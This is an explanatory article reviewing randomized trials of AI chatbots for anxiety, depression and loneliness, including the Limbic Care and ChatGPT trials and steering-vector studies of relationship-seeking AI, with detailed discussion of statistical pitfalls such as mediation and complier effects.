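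The workbook group's larger fall in anxiety probably means little, because that group started about a point higher on the GAD-7 and had more room to improve. The main analysis compared the groups' weekly rates of improvement. Over six weeks, its estimates amount to a 0.2-point advantage for the workbook on the GAD-7, with a confidence interval from 0.75 points in the workbook's favour to 0.4 in the app's. On the PHQ-9, the app had a 0.3-point advantage, with an interval from 0.3 points in the workbook's favour to 0.9 in the app's. The groups also did not differ in sleep problems or daily functioning.

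McFadyen's team designed the trial to detect a difference of 0.8 points on the GAD-7, and the interval for that measure excludes an advantage that large for the app. The team also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. For both anxiety and depression, the results were about six times as likely if the groups did not differ as if they did, though this ratio depends on how large a difference the team assumed in the second case.

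All six researchers held shares in Limbic, according to the disclosures in *AI-enabled conversational agent increases engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy* (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper. Five worked for the company and the sixth was a paid consultant. Limbic also funded the whole trial, and its staff wrote the workbook. Bias towards the app is unlikely to explain the finding that it did not reduce symptoms more than a workbook, but it is a bigger concern in the secondary findings. The abstract of the 2024 version concluded that such apps can "improve clinical outcomes" through personalisation. The 2026 version reports no overall improvement in symptoms over the workbook and treats the evidence on personalisation as exploratory.

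The trial found no sign that the app was less safe than the workbook. About 37% of the app group and 38% of the workbook group reported at least one adverse event, such as an injury or stress at work, and none was serious. By the rule of three, having no serious events among 322 people is still consistent with a true rate as high as about 1 in 107. The trial also excluded people who said they were at risk of harming themselves. Limbic used only fixed versions of the language model, which avoids one of the problems with Tessa.

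The team did not measure emotional dependence. The closest measure was how likely people thought they were to see a human therapist, which rose equally in both groups. This is more reassuring than the result of the Kai trial, in which users became less likely to say they would seek traditional therapy. But dependence had little chance to develop in an hour of use spread over six weeks.

### Why more use might not help

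Perhaps neither format did much and both groups mostly improved on their own. The trial can't rule this out because it had no untreated group. McFadyen's team argues against it on the grounds that people on waitlists typically improve less than these participants did. But the waitlist group in the Therabot trial improved by 2.6 points on the PHQ-9 in four weeks, almost as much as both groups here did in six weeks, though its members had started out more depressed.

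The team also found that people who used their material more than the median for their group improved by about 0.9 points more on the GAD-7 over six weeks. As in the Kai trial, people chose how much to use, so this finding is observational even though the data come from a randomized trial. *Smartphone CBT engagement and depressive symptoms*, which examines use within one group of a Japanese randomized trial, also describes itself as an observational study.

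The planning of the Limbic trial shows how such comparisons can mislead. To estimate how large an effect to expect, the team looked at 240 NHS patients in therapy who could also use Limbic Care. The 147 who had chosen to install it and log in improved by about 0.8 points more on the GAD-7 than the 93 who never logged in. When the trial assigned the app at random, no such advantage appeared. The two comparisons also differ in other ways, since the NHS patients had a therapist as well and those who didn't use the app were not given a workbook instead. Still, patients who choose to install an app may well be the ones who would have improved more anyway.

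Another possibility is that both groups got too little therapy for the difference to matter. Over six weeks, the average app user spent only slightly longer in the app than one session of Beating the Blues takes. Or the first 15 minutes may have provided most of the benefit, for instance by giving people one useful idea, so the app users' extra 45 minutes added little.

Poor therapeutic technique is a less obvious explanation. *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions* (Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues, 2026) reports that Limbic's AI agents scored higher than licensed CBT therapists on a scale of therapeutic skill. But the scale measures the quality of the conversation, and a skilful conversation may not change how someone feels a month later.

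McFadyen's team prefers the explanation that people had no guidance on which parts of the app to use. The team cites outcomes among people who used the guided sessions, and an earlier observational study in which patients in group therapy seemed to benefit from Limbic Care when clinicians directed them to relevant content each week.

### People who chose the guided sessions

Of the 322 people given the app, 94 (29%) completed guided sessions. Within the app group, people who completed more sessions had larger improvements in anxiety and daily functioning, but not in depression. The researchers tested four features of the app against four outcomes and did not correct for running 16 tests. The two findings had p-values of 0.006 and 0.007. A strict correction for 16 tests would require a value below about 0.003, so neither would be significant.

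The researchers then compared these 94 people with the 90 workbook users who had viewed at least six pages for at least five minutes. Anxiety, depression and sleep improved at similar rates in both groups. Daily functioning improved more in the guided-session group, by about 2.2 points over six weeks on a 40-point scale of how much people's problems interfere with work, home and relationships. The researchers adjusted for several background differences between the groups and for total time on the material. They acknowledge that motivation, which they did not measure, could still explain the result.

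Suppose 40% of app users choose guided sessions and improve by 6 points, while the other 60% improve by 3. The app group improves by an average of 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 3 = 4.2 points. The workbook group also improves by 4.2. An analyst who compares session users with the whole workbook group will find an advantage of 1.8 points, even if the sessions did nothing.

| Improvement in points | People who choose sessions if offered (40%) | Everyone else (60%) | Average |
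|---|---|---|---|
| App group | 6 | 3 | 4.2 |
| Workbook group, if the app makes no difference to anyone | 6 | 3 | 4.2 |
| Workbook group, if the app helps some and harms others | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 |

In the second row, the workbook group contains the same kind of people as the app group. The 40 per cent who would have chosen guided sessions improve by 6 points without any, perhaps because they are more determined to get better, so selection alone produces the gap. In the third row, the sessions add 1.8 points for the people who choose them. The two groups' averages can then match only if the app leaves everyone else 1.2 points worse off than the workbook would have (0.4 × 1.8 = 0.6 × 1.2).

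Analysts can see the app group's row but only the average for the workbook group, since nobody there could choose a session. Both explanations fit these data. The first is simpler because it doesn't need a benefit and a harm to happen to cancel out. In a real trial the averages are uncertain, so the sessions could also provide a small benefit that is too diluted to detect.

Researchers can improve on the simple comparison by using people's answers at the start of a trial to predict who would choose the sessions. They can then compare app and workbook users who were equally likely to choose them. This comparison is fairer, but only to the extent that the starting questionnaires cover whatever leads people to choose the sessions.

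### Mediation analysis

For Limbic Care, an obvious candidate for a mediator is minutes of use. The simplest mediation analysis fits two equations:

*M = i₁ + aZ + e₁*

*Y = i₂ + c′Z + bM + e₂*

Here *Z* is 1 for people assigned to the app and 0 for people assigned to the workbook, *M* is minutes of use, and *Y* is improvement. The terms *i₁* and *i₂* are constants, and *e₁* and *e₂* stand for everything else that affects each person's use and improvement. The path from assignment to the mediator, *a*, is the extra minutes the app produces. The path from the mediator to the outcome, *b*, is the extra improvement that goes with each extra minute among people in the same group. The indirect effect is the product of the two, *ab*. The direct effect, *c′*, is the app's effect on improvement by routes other than minutes of use, and the total effect is *c′ + ab*.

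Random assignment gives a sound estimate of *a*, which was about 45 minutes in the Limbic trial, and of the total effect, but not of *b*. *Causal Mediation Analysis in the Presence of Post-treatment Confounding Variables* explains that people's level of a mediator results from their response to the treatment, so researchers usually cannot assign it at random. Someone who used the app for two hours may differ in many ways from someone who used it for ten minutes.

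An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose minutes of use have no effect, and half of each group is highly motivated. Motivated people improve by 4 points and the others by 2, whichever format they get. Motivated people also use the workbook for 30 minutes or the app for 75, while the others use the workbook for 0 minutes or the app for 45. The group averages are then 15 minutes for the workbook and 60 for the app, close to the real ones, and both groups improve by an average of 3 points.

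Within each group, 30 extra minutes go with 2 extra points of improvement, so *b* is 1/15 of a point per minute. The indirect effect is 45 × 1/15 = 3 points. Because the total effect is zero, the direct effect is −3. An analyst would conclude that the app helped people by getting them to use it more and harmed them just as much in some other way, although in this example it did neither.

To interpret *b* as a causal effect, analysts have to assume that the level of the mediator is as good as random among people in the same group with the same measured characteristics. *Causal mediation and sensitivity analysis for mixed-scale data* illustrates the problem with the JOBS II study, in which the mediator was people's confidence in searching for a job. Because the researchers did not randomize confidence, they had to assume that they had measured everything that affected both confidence and the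 outcome, an assumption that the study's data could not disprove.

Analysts usually adjust for the confounders they have measured. *Causal Mediation Analysis of the Effects of Pain Education on Disability*, a 2026 study of people with chronic back pain, considered age, sex, and starting levels of pain, disability and the mediator. It also had to assume that the treatment did not change anything that affects both the mediator and the outcome. A chatbot could easily violate this assumption. A warm first conversation might make users more hopeful, and that hope might lead them to use the chatbot more and also improve their mood. Analysts who ignore hope will attribute its benefit to use, but adjusting for it in the ordinary way will remove part of the chatbot's effect.

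Measuring the mediator before the outcome helps because later recovery cannot have caused earlier use, but motivation can still influence both. Analysts can also calculate how strong an unmeasured common cause would have to be to explain away the indirect effect, which at least lets readers judge whether a cause that strong is plausible.

The Limbic trial's two randomized comparisons, of use and of symptoms, are more informative than a mediation model would be. People used the app much more than the workbook, but their symptoms did not improve more. So the kind of extra use the app produced did not noticeably improve symptoms on average, unless something else about the app offset the benefit.

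### The effect among people who use what they are offered

Someone deciding whether to start using an app may want to know what it does for people who actually use it. Intention-to-treat analysis does not answer that, and comparing only the users with the control group brings back the selection problem. Hesser (2020), in *Estimating causal effects of internet interventions in the context of nonadherence*, explains a third option, the complier average causal effect. Compliers are people who use a treatment if they are offered it and do not use it otherwise. The effect among them is:

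*effect among compliers = average effect of the offer ÷ difference in uptake*

Suppose that 70% of people offered an app use it, 10% of the control group find it on their own, and the offer improves scores by 1.5 points on average. The difference in uptake is 60 percentage points, so the effect among compliers is 1.5 ÷ 0.6 = 2.5 points. Some people would never use the app, and others would use it regardless. The offer does not change whether these people use it, so the whole difference in average scores must come from the remaining 60%, who use the app only if offered it.

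This comparison keeps the benefit of random assignment, but it needs further assumptions. One, which is usually safe, is that nobody uses the app only when it is not offered. Another is that one person's assignment does not affect anyone else's outcome. Hesser gives the example of a husband and wife in the same trial, whose moods may affect each other. Participants might also pass their course material to people in the control group, who would then get a different version of the treatment, without a therapist's guidance.

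The assumption most likely to fail for a therapy app is that the offer has no effect on people who don't take it up. Hesser points out that people who are given a treatment and don't use it may feel demoralised by the missed opportunity. The assumption can also fail if researchers set the threshold for counting someone as a user too high. If only people who finish five sessions count as users, but three sessions already help, the calculation will attribute some of the benefit for partial users to those who finished, and the estimate will be too high.

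Hesser's worked example comes from a 309-person trial of online therapy for irritable bowel syndrome. One group got the full treatment and the other got the same treatment without exposure exercises, in which people face the symptoms and situations they fear. Only 55% of the full-treatment group reached the exposure module. The effect size was 0.42 for everyone assigned to the full treatment and 0.76 among compliers. Comparing only those who reached the module with the whole control group gave 0.58, which has no clear causal meaning.

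*Non-adherence in randomised controlled trials* (Mostazir, Buckman and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to seven trials of depression treatments, including one of online CBT called IPCRESS. Being offered the therapy lowered scores on the Beck inventory by 7.0 points on average. About 61% of the group offered it complied, and the estimated effect among them was 11.4 points. But when the analysts compared compliers directly with the control group, the difference was only 7.5 points. Non-compliers must therefore have done well too, by a rough calculation five or six points better than the control group's average. They may have been going to recover anyway. Or they may have benefited from a few sessions, in which case the 11.4-point estimate is too high.

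Across all seven trials, the effect among compliers was only 0.10 standard deviations larger than the intention-to-treat effect. Mostazir and colleagues recommend that trials routinely report both, which is sensible as long as readers know that the complier effect depends on more assumptions.

Low uptake also makes the estimate much less precise. *Efficacy and cost-effectiveness of a digital guided self-management intervention to support transition* tested an online program for people leaving intensive treatment for anorexia and their carers. Only 20% of the pairs used it enough to meet the researchers' standard. On a distress scale, the estimated effect of using the program was 3.1 points, with an interval from −26.9 to 33.1, which is too wide to be useful. Dividing by 0.2, the share of pairs who used the program enough, makes the interval about five times as wide.

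The same calculation can roughly estimate the effect of Limbic's guided sessions. If the sessions were the only cause of any difference between the app and the workbook, the group difference in anxiety would come entirely from the 29% who completed them. Dividing the trial's interval by 0.29 gives a range from 2.6 points worse to 1.3 points better. A modest benefit is still possible, although the best estimate is slightly negative. The assumption is doubtful, because people who skipped the sessions still had a chatbot and the workbook group did not.

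### Randomizing the components

Randomizing who gets part of a treatment is a more reliable way to find out whether that part works. McFadyen's team suggests doing this for Limbic Care's features. Researchers have already done it for online CBT in a British trial, IMPROVE-2. *Implementing multifactorial psychotherapy research in online virtual environments (IMPROVE-2)* (Watkins, Newbold and colleagues, 2016) describes the trial's design, which divided the therapy into seven components, with a hypothesis about how each might work.

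| Component | Intended effect |
|---|---|
| Activity scheduling | More frequent rewarding activities |
| Absorption training | Fuller involvement in rewarding activities |
| Functional analysis | Less avoidance and brooding, by identifying what triggers them |
| Thought challenging | Less negative thinking |
| Concreteness training | Less overgeneralising |
| Relaxation | Less physical tension |
| Self-compassion training | A stronger sense of safety and comfort |

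Each of the seven components can be present or absent, which gives 2⁷ = 128 possible versions of the therapy. Watkins and colleagues used a fractional factorial design with 32 of these versions, chosen so that each component is present in 16 and absent from the other 16. To estimate the effect of relaxation, for example, analysts compare everyone who got it with everyone who did not. The other six components are equally common in both groups, so they should not bias the comparison.

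This design is efficient because every participant counts in all seven comparisons. To detect an effect size of 0.2, seven separate two-group trials would need about 5,600 people, while a factorial trial can test all seven components with about 800. But with only 32 versions, the effect of each component is mixed with the joint effects of certain combinations of three or more, so the analysts have to assume that those joint effects are negligible.

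The design also solves much of the problem with waitlists. Everyone gets a credible online therapy with the same structure and the same amount of therapist support, whether or not it includes relaxation. Hope and attention should therefore be about equal between the groups, and any difference should come from relaxation itself.

Watkins, Newbold and colleagues (2023) reported the results in *Investigation of active ingredients within internet cognitive-behavioral therapy for depression*. The trial included 767 adults who scored at least 10 on the PHQ-9. On average, their scores were 7.8 points below the starting level at the end of treatment and 8.6 points below it six months later. But six of the seven components made no detectable difference at either time. Of those six, functional analysis made the largest difference at the end of treatment, 0.09 points, with a 90% confidence interval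 from 0.56 points better to 0.39 worse. Watkins had earlier predicted that components like functional analysis would have the largest lasting effect.

Absorption training was the only exception. It made no significant difference at the end of treatment, but six months later people who had received it scored 0.54 points lower (0.11 to 0.97). This may be a chance finding. With seven components tested at two time points and 90% intervals, about 1.4 of the 14 tests would look significant on average even if no component had any effect. Only 66% of participants completed the six-month follow-up.

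Watkins and colleagues conclude that the improvement probably came from natural recovery, positive expectations, and features that all the components share, such as structure and making plans. IMPROVE-2 cannot separate these because it had no untreated group. The 7.8-point fall is therefore weak evidence of how well the therapy works as a whole.

The components may still be useful but interchangeable. If any one exercise is enough to get a depressed person started, adding relaxation to three others will achieve little, even though relaxation alone might have helped. Most participants received three or four components and everyone had at least one, so the trial was poorly suited to testing this.

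IMPROVE-2 handled early dropout in a way that would suit app trials. In a pilot study, about 40% of people who agreed to take part never logged on or stopped before finishing the first module, so the team randomized only people who had completed an introductory module. The findings therefore apply only to fairly motivated patients, but the comparison between groups is still fair because the selection happened before random assignment.

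Factorial trials can also improve the study of mediators because, as *Factorial Designs Help to Understand How Psychological Therapy Works* argues, they let researchers examine each component's mediator separately. If thought challenging reduces negative thinking and relaxation does not, that supports the theory behind thought challenging. But the step from less negative thinking to less depression still isn't randomized.

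The approach also works with phone apps. *Components of smartphone cognitive-behavioural therapy for subthreshold depression among 1093 university students* (Sakata, Toyomoto et al., 2022) used a factorial trial to test the parts of a CBT app. Researchers can vary how a generative chatbot behaves as well as which exercises it offers, and British teams have varied chatbots' social behaviour.

For Limbic Care, the simplest trial would switch guided sessions on for half the users and off for the rest. But some users with access won't do the sessions, which lowers the average effect. Suppose the sessions reduce GAD-7 anxiety scores by one point among people who do them. If only 29% do, the average effect is 0.29 points. Individual changes on the GAD-7 had a standard deviation of about 4, so the effect size would be about 0.07, and the trial would need roughly 3,000 people in each group. If reminders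 raised uptake to 80%, and the sessions helped the extra users equally, about 400 in each group would be enough.

Researchers could instead wait until a user asks for a guided session, then randomly provide either the session or an ordinary exercise. Both groups would have asked for a session, so differences in motivation could not explain the result. Detecting a one-point effect would take about 260 people in each group, which would require about 1,800 app users at the original uptake.

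## The four-week ChatGPT trial: loneliness, dependence and amount of use

Researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, measured emotional dependence in a four-week trial of ChatGPT, which the trials of Therabot, Kai and Limbic Care had not done. They published a first version of the results in March 2025 as *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers randomly assigned how people talked to ChatGPT and what they talked about, but people decided for themselves how long to talk, so the trial cannot show that heavy use made people lonelier. News coverage still concentrated on heavy users, and the headline in Fortune (2025) began "ChatGPT might be making frequent users more lonely".

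### Nine conditions and four questionnaires

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper by the same team, describes the trial. The team recruited 2,539 people online, of whom 981 completed the study. It gave participants ChatGPT accounts and asked them to use these for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They could use the accounts for longer if they liked, and the team paid them $100 for finishing.

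The team randomly assigned each person one of three ways to use ChatGPT: typing, speaking with an engaging voice, or speaking with a professional and emotionally distant voice. Both voices used ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, with hidden instructions that set their manner. The team also randomly assigned each person one of three kinds of conversation: personal, with a daily prompt such as reflecting on a treasured memory; non-personal, with prompts such as learning to budget; or open-ended, where people talked about whatever they wanted. This made nine conditions, with about 109 people in each.

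| Outcome | Questionnaire | What it asks about | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | ULS-8, a short form of the UCLA scale | How often people lack companionship or feel left out | 1 to 4 |
| Socialising | LSNS-6, the Lubben Social Network Scale | How many relatives and friends people hear from at least once a month, or could call on for help | 0 to 5 |
| Emotional dependence | ADS-9, the Affective Dependence Scale | Feeling a need for the chatbot and distress at being without it | 1 to 5 |
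| Problematic use | PCUS, the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale | Signs of compulsive use, such as preoccupation and loss of control | 1 to 5 |

Three of these measures could easily miss a change. The socialising questionnaire counts people, so someone who goes from seeing a friend weekly to seeing them monthly may get the same score. The team first measured dependence and problematic use at the end of week one, presumably because few people can depend on an account they have just received. Any dependence that formed in the first week was therefore included in the starting level.

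### What changed between the two versions

The team revised the paper in October 2025. The MIT Media Lab's website lists it as *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The abstract there differs from the first version's on the main question.

| | March 2025 | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Voice compared with text | Less loneliness, dependence and problematic use, after adjusting for time spent | No significant effect |
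| Personal topics compared with open-ended conversation | More loneliness, but less dependence and problematic use, after adjusting for time spent | No significant effect |
| People who used ChatGPT more | Lonelier, and socialised less | Consistently worse outcomes, whatever their condition |

Claims that the trial showed voice chatbots relieve loneliness, or that personal conversations increase it, rely on results that the researchers no longer report.

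The first version's results were doubtful anyway because they were adjusted for time spent with ChatGPT. Random assignment may have affected how much time people spent, so comparing people who spent equal time can undo the benefit of randomizing. Suppose the mode has no effect on loneliness, and half of each group has a bad month and ends the trial with a loneliness score of 3, while everyone else ends with 2. In the text group, people having a bad month chat for 10 minutes a day and the others for 5. Speaking takes longer, so in the voice group the figures are 15 and 10. Among people who chat for 10 minutes a day, text users score 3 and voice users score 2, so voice appears to reduce loneliness even though it has no effect.

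Both groups average 2.5. But among people who chatted for 10 minutes, the text users are in a bad month and score 3, while the voice users are fine and score 2. Comparing only these people makes voice seem to reduce loneliness by one point. Adjusting for loneliness at the start of the trial would not help if the bad month began later.

Mode and topic may still matter despite the revised result. Each mode had about 327 people, which by the formula used for the Therabot trial is enough to detect an effect size of about 0.22, or a somewhat smaller one after adjusting for starting scores. The trial could have missed a smaller effect, particularly at five minutes of use a day. The results also cover only people who finished, and 61% of those recruited did not. If lonely people gave up on the distant voice more often than on the engaging one, for example, the remaining groups would no longer be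 comparable. The nine conditions ended up similar in size, which is mildly reassuring, but they could still contain different kinds of people.

### Why heavy users were lonelier

MIT Media Lab says the trial was designed to identify the causal effects of ChatGPT's features and of types of use. Amount of use was neither a feature nor a type of use. In both versions of the paper, people who used ChatGPT more did worse, but there are several possible reasons.

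Talking to ChatGPT may have taken the place of talking to people, or loneliness may have led people to use ChatGPT more. A breakup, a move or a lost job could also have left people both lonelier and with more free time. All three explanations could be true. In a survey described by PsyPost, emotional isolation predicted later use of chatbots for company, and that use predicted later isolation. Cathy Fang, who led the trial, said in AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions* that further research would have to establish the direction of influence.

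Adjusting for starting scores solves part of this problem. It compares people who had the same loneliness score on the first day, so heavy users cannot look worse just because they started with higher scores. But an eight-item questionnaire is imprecise. Some people are lonelier than their scores suggest, and they may both use ChatGPT more and report more loneliness later. The adjustment also cannot account for anything that happened during the month.

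Ophir, Tikochinski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing promise and concern in AI therapy*, criticised the first version on these grounds. They are right that the amount of use was not randomized and that reverse causality is a serious possibility. Their statistical argument is weaker, because the analysis took starting scores into account. They imagine a participant, Jonny, who starts with the worst possible loneliness score, improves a lot, and still ends up lonelier than most people. They say the analysis would link his chatbot use with loneliness instead of improvement. But Jonny finished much less lonely than his starting score would predict, so if he was a heavy user, his results would make heavy use look helpful.

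They also recommend analysing the change in each person's score. When the starting score is already in the model, this makes no difference to the estimated effect of use:

*final = a + b × start + c × use*

*final − start = a + (b − 1) × start + c × use*

Subtracting the starting score from both sides of the first equation gives the second, so *c*, the coefficient for use, is the same in both. Participants chose how much to use ChatGPT, so those who used it more may have differed from the rest in other ways, and rearranging the scores can't correct for that.

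Ophir and colleagues make a better point about how little ChatGPT was used. Participants averaged 5.32 minutes a day, barely above the minimum, and even the heaviest user averaged less than 28. Ophir and colleagues find it implausible that such brief use could make people lonelier. It does seem too little time to displace friendships, though a few minutes could replace a phone call.

Phang and colleagues divided participants into tenths by how long they used ChatGPT. They found significant falls in socialising and significant rises in dependence and problematic use in the top tenths, but do not report a similar trend for loneliness, the outcome that made the headlines. Some link between use and dependence is expected from the definitions, because someone who feels a need for ChatGPT will tend to use it more. Heavy use could therefore be a symptom of dependence, a cause of it, or both.

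The randomized conditions give a little indirect evidence about whether longer use did harm. The most common condition among the heaviest tenth of users was the engaging voice with no set topic. If that combination made people talk longer, and talking longer did harm, people assigned to it should have ended up worse off on average. The revised analysis found no significant effect of any condition. But the heaviest tenth was only about 98 people spread over nine conditions, so real harm to them might barely have changed the averages.

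A better test would randomize the amount of use, as Ophir and colleagues recommend. Researchers have already done this with social media. *Loneliness and Problematic Social Media Use Among Adolescents* cites a three-week experiment in which students who limited their use to 30 minutes a day became less lonely and less depressed than a control group, and a randomized trial in which people who deactivated their Facebook accounts spent more time on offline activities, including seeing friends and family. For ChatGPT, researchers could recruit people who already use it for an hour or more a day and randomly give half of them a daily limit. This would be more informative than asking occasional users to talk to it for longer, because the concern is mainly about heavy users.

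### No group without a chatbot

Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the random assignment could show whether one way of using it was better than another, but not whether using it was better than not using it. If five minutes a day had made everyone slightly lonelier, or slightly less lonely, the change would have appeared in all nine conditions, and comparing them would not have revealed it.

In the first version, participants as a whole ended the month less lonely but also socialising less. These are changes over time without a comparison group, like the 51% fall in depression that Dartmouth advertised for Therabot. They therefore don't establish that ChatGPT met a need for company that people would otherwise have met with friends, which would be an important finding about dependence. Regression to the mean could account for the fall in loneliness. How much people socialise may change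 with the season, and they may answer the same questions differently the second time.

Ophir and colleagues treat the fall in loneliness as the trial's main result and find it plausible because people benefit from feeling heard. They hold this claim of benefit to a lower standard than the claim of harm. The finding they quote also includes the claim that loneliness fell most with the engaging voice, which the revised version does not support. Elsewhere they are more careful, warning that four weeks is too short to rule out lasting dependence and that people in distress may react differently.

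A group that received nothing would have shown whether loneliness fell on its own, and a group that wrote in a diary for five minutes a day would have been a stronger comparison. Even with either group, the result would apply only to adults using a general-purpose chatbot. AI Frontiers notes that the trial excluded people under 18 and that companion apps may affect people quite differently.

### Finding emotional conversations in ChatGPT's logs

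Most participants in the trial used ChatGPT only as much as required, so the trial was poorly suited to studying heavy users. Phang and colleagues therefore also analysed more than 3 million conversations from ordinary ChatGPT accounts. Most of the team worked at OpenAI or had collaborated with it on the trial, so the analysis was not an independent check of the company's product.

The team wrote 25 automated classifiers so that people wouldn't have to read private conversations. Each classifier prompts a language model to answer yes, no or unsure to a question about a conversation, such as whether ChatGPT called the user by a pet name. Five broad classifiers first check for signs of loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low self-esteem or dependence. The other 20 are narrower, and the program runs them if a relevant broad classifier is positive. Twelve of these cover the user's messages,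 such as requests for support or expressions of affection, six cover ChatGPT's, and two cover exchanges between them.

Running the narrower classifiers only on conversations that the broad ones flag saves a lot of computing, because most conversations contain little emotion. But it also means the narrower classifiers are never run on conversations that the broad ones miss. The team checked each classifier against only a small set of examples. It presents the results as general patterns and says that individual conversations may be misclassified.

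The main analysis compared "power users" with a random sample of Advanced Voice Mode users. A power user was anyone who ranked in the top 1,000 for messages sent in that mode on at least one day. Power users triggered every classifier more often than the random sample did, and some classifiers more than twice as often.

Emotional use was concentrated in a small minority, even among power users. The team ranked about 6,000 power users who talked mostly in English by how often each classifier flagged their conversations. For most classifiers, the majority of users had fewer than 1% of their conversations flagged, or none. Only the top tenth had conversations flagged regularly, and a few people had more than half of theirs flagged. An average across all ChatGPT users would barely reflect these people.

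The team also followed power users who had used voice on at least 14 days. Emotional signs mostly stayed level or declined over time, but they increased for a small group. This is some evidence against the idea that heavy use usually develops into attachment. The logs could not show whether the increase in the small group came from ChatGPT's replies or from something else, such as a divorce.

Usage logs can be misleading about whether speaking to ChatGPT makes conversations more emotional. In a preliminary sample of 398,707 logged conversations, most classifiers for emotional signs were positive 3 to 10 times as often for voice as for text. But when the same team ran the classifiers on conversations from the trial, which randomly assigned participants to voice or text, ChatGPT's own messages showed emotional signs more often in text than in either voice mode. Much of the difference in the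 logs probably comes from who chooses voice and what they use it for, since many people type to ChatGPT about work.

In the trial conversations, the engaging voice showed more emotional signs than the neutral voice, so the hidden instructions worked, but users did not respond with noticeably more emotion of their own. In realist terms, the trial changed the resource but apparently not users' response to it, which might be why the two voices had similar effects on loneliness and dependence. A few minutes a day may also have been too little for a warmer voice to make a difference.

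### OpenAI's figures on emotional reliance

In October 2025 OpenAI published an estimate of how common dependence is among all its users. Gizmodo reports that 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of "emotional reliance on AI". SiliconANGLE (2025) gives the number of weekly users as 800 million, so that is about 1.2 million people a week. DIGIT also gives a figure for messages, 0.03%.

OpenAI uses the term for a concerning pattern of use, such as exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations, and not for healthy engagement. The estimate is worded more loosely. EMARKETER's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says* describes it as the share of users whose conversations indicate "heightened emotional attachment", which a person could have without neglecting anyone.

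The definition is close to that of emotional dependence in the trial's questionnaire, but OpenAI looks for signs in what people type or say to ChatGPT, while the trial's participants reported how they felt. Someone who has stopped seeing friends may never mention it to ChatGPT. The 0.15% figure cannot be compared with the survey in which 76% of users showed light to moderate dependence, both because OpenAI's method can miss people like this and because the survey's scale counted much milder cases.

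OpenAI cautioned that such conversations are rare and hard to detect. Rarity is a serious problem for any classifier. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 in every million users are dependent, and a classifier catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of everyone else. It will flag 800 dependent users and 999 others, so more than half of the people flagged are not dependent, even though the total, 0.18% of users, looks reasonable. A small change in the false alarm rate could also make dependence appear to rise or fall when it had not changed.

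The weekly figure is also a poor guide to duration. Flagging the same 1.2 million people every week would suggest lasting dependence in a small group, whereas flagging different people each week would mean that many more were affected, though perhaps only during a difficult period. OpenAI could distinguish these cases by following accounts over time, as Phang and colleagues did with power users.

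### What logs and surveys can each show

Phang and colleagues also surveyed ChatGPT users with an 11-question pop-up. They got 4,076 responses, 1,743 from power users and 2,333 from the comparison sample. Power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, to find it more comfortable than talking face to face, and to be distressed by changes to its voice or personality. But the two groups gave broadly similar answers, and only a minority of each considered it a friend.

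The similarity is surprising because power users triggered the classifiers much more often. One explanation is that the heaviest emotional users are too few to affect a group's average. Another is that they did not answer the questionnaire, which was optional and appeared only on ChatGPT's website. Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on phones, so people who mainly talked to ChatGPT by voice might never have seen the questionnaire.

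Logs avoid this problem and don't rely on memory. Their main advantage for studying mechanisms is that they record both sides of a conversation in order. An analyst can check whether ChatGPT used affectionate language before the user did or only returned it, and whether people come back sooner after a warm conversation. Few users could answer these questions accurately in a survey. Logs can also reveal behaviour that users would rather not admit or haven't noticed, such as a gradual shift from asking for recipes to asking for comfort.

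But logs cover only the conversation, so they don't record whether a user phoned a friend afterwards or why somebody talks to ChatGPT at midnight. Researchers can use a survey to ask about both, and about how users feel when ChatGPT is unavailable, for which logs could provide only indirect evidence after an outage.

Phang and colleagues could link survey answers to conversations for about 400 people, and those who considered ChatGPT a friend also triggered the broad classifiers more often. This suggests that the classifiers detect something users recognise in themselves. The correlation does not show whether ChatGPT's behaviour led people to see it as a friend, or whether people who already saw it that way got warmer replies. British researchers have since tested the first possibility by randomly varying how far an AI seeks a relationship with its users.

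## UK trials that varied how far an AI seeks a relationship

People come to see an AI as more of a friend when it acts like one. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to friendlier or colder versions of the same language model. On a scale from 0 (more like a tool) to 100 (more like a friend), people with the friendlier versions rated their AI 14.5 points higher than people with the colder ones (confidence interval 11.7 to 17.3). The average participant still considered it more of a tool.

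Kirk and colleagues, mostly from the University of Oxford and the government's UK AI Security Institute, varied what they call relationship-seeking behaviour. This includes humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, self-disclosure and personal interest in the user. Critics of companion apps suspect that such behaviour makes people emotionally dependent. The Therabot and Kai trials could not test this because they compared a whole chatbot with something else. Kirk and colleagues gave every participant a chatbot and randomized how much it sought a relationship, which in realist terms is a resource rather than a mechanism.

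### Changing a model's behaviour from the inside

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer represents every word or word fragment as a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes the result to the next layer. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which researchers add to the activations at one layer:

*h′ = h + λv*

Here *h* stands for the original activations, *v* for the steering vector and *λ* for its strength. A *λ* of 1 adds one copy of the vector, −1 subtracts one, and 0 leaves the model unchanged. Kirk and colleagues used strengths of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. They steered Llama-3.1-70B, a Meta model that anyone can download, because steering requires access to a model's activations.

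To find the vector, the team had language models write thousands of test cases, each with a relationship-seeking reply and a relationship-avoiding one. A training procedure then adjusted *v* until adding it made the relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made the relationship-avoiding ones more likely. The team trained 32 vectors this way and picked one that changed behaviour strongly without making the replies incoherent.

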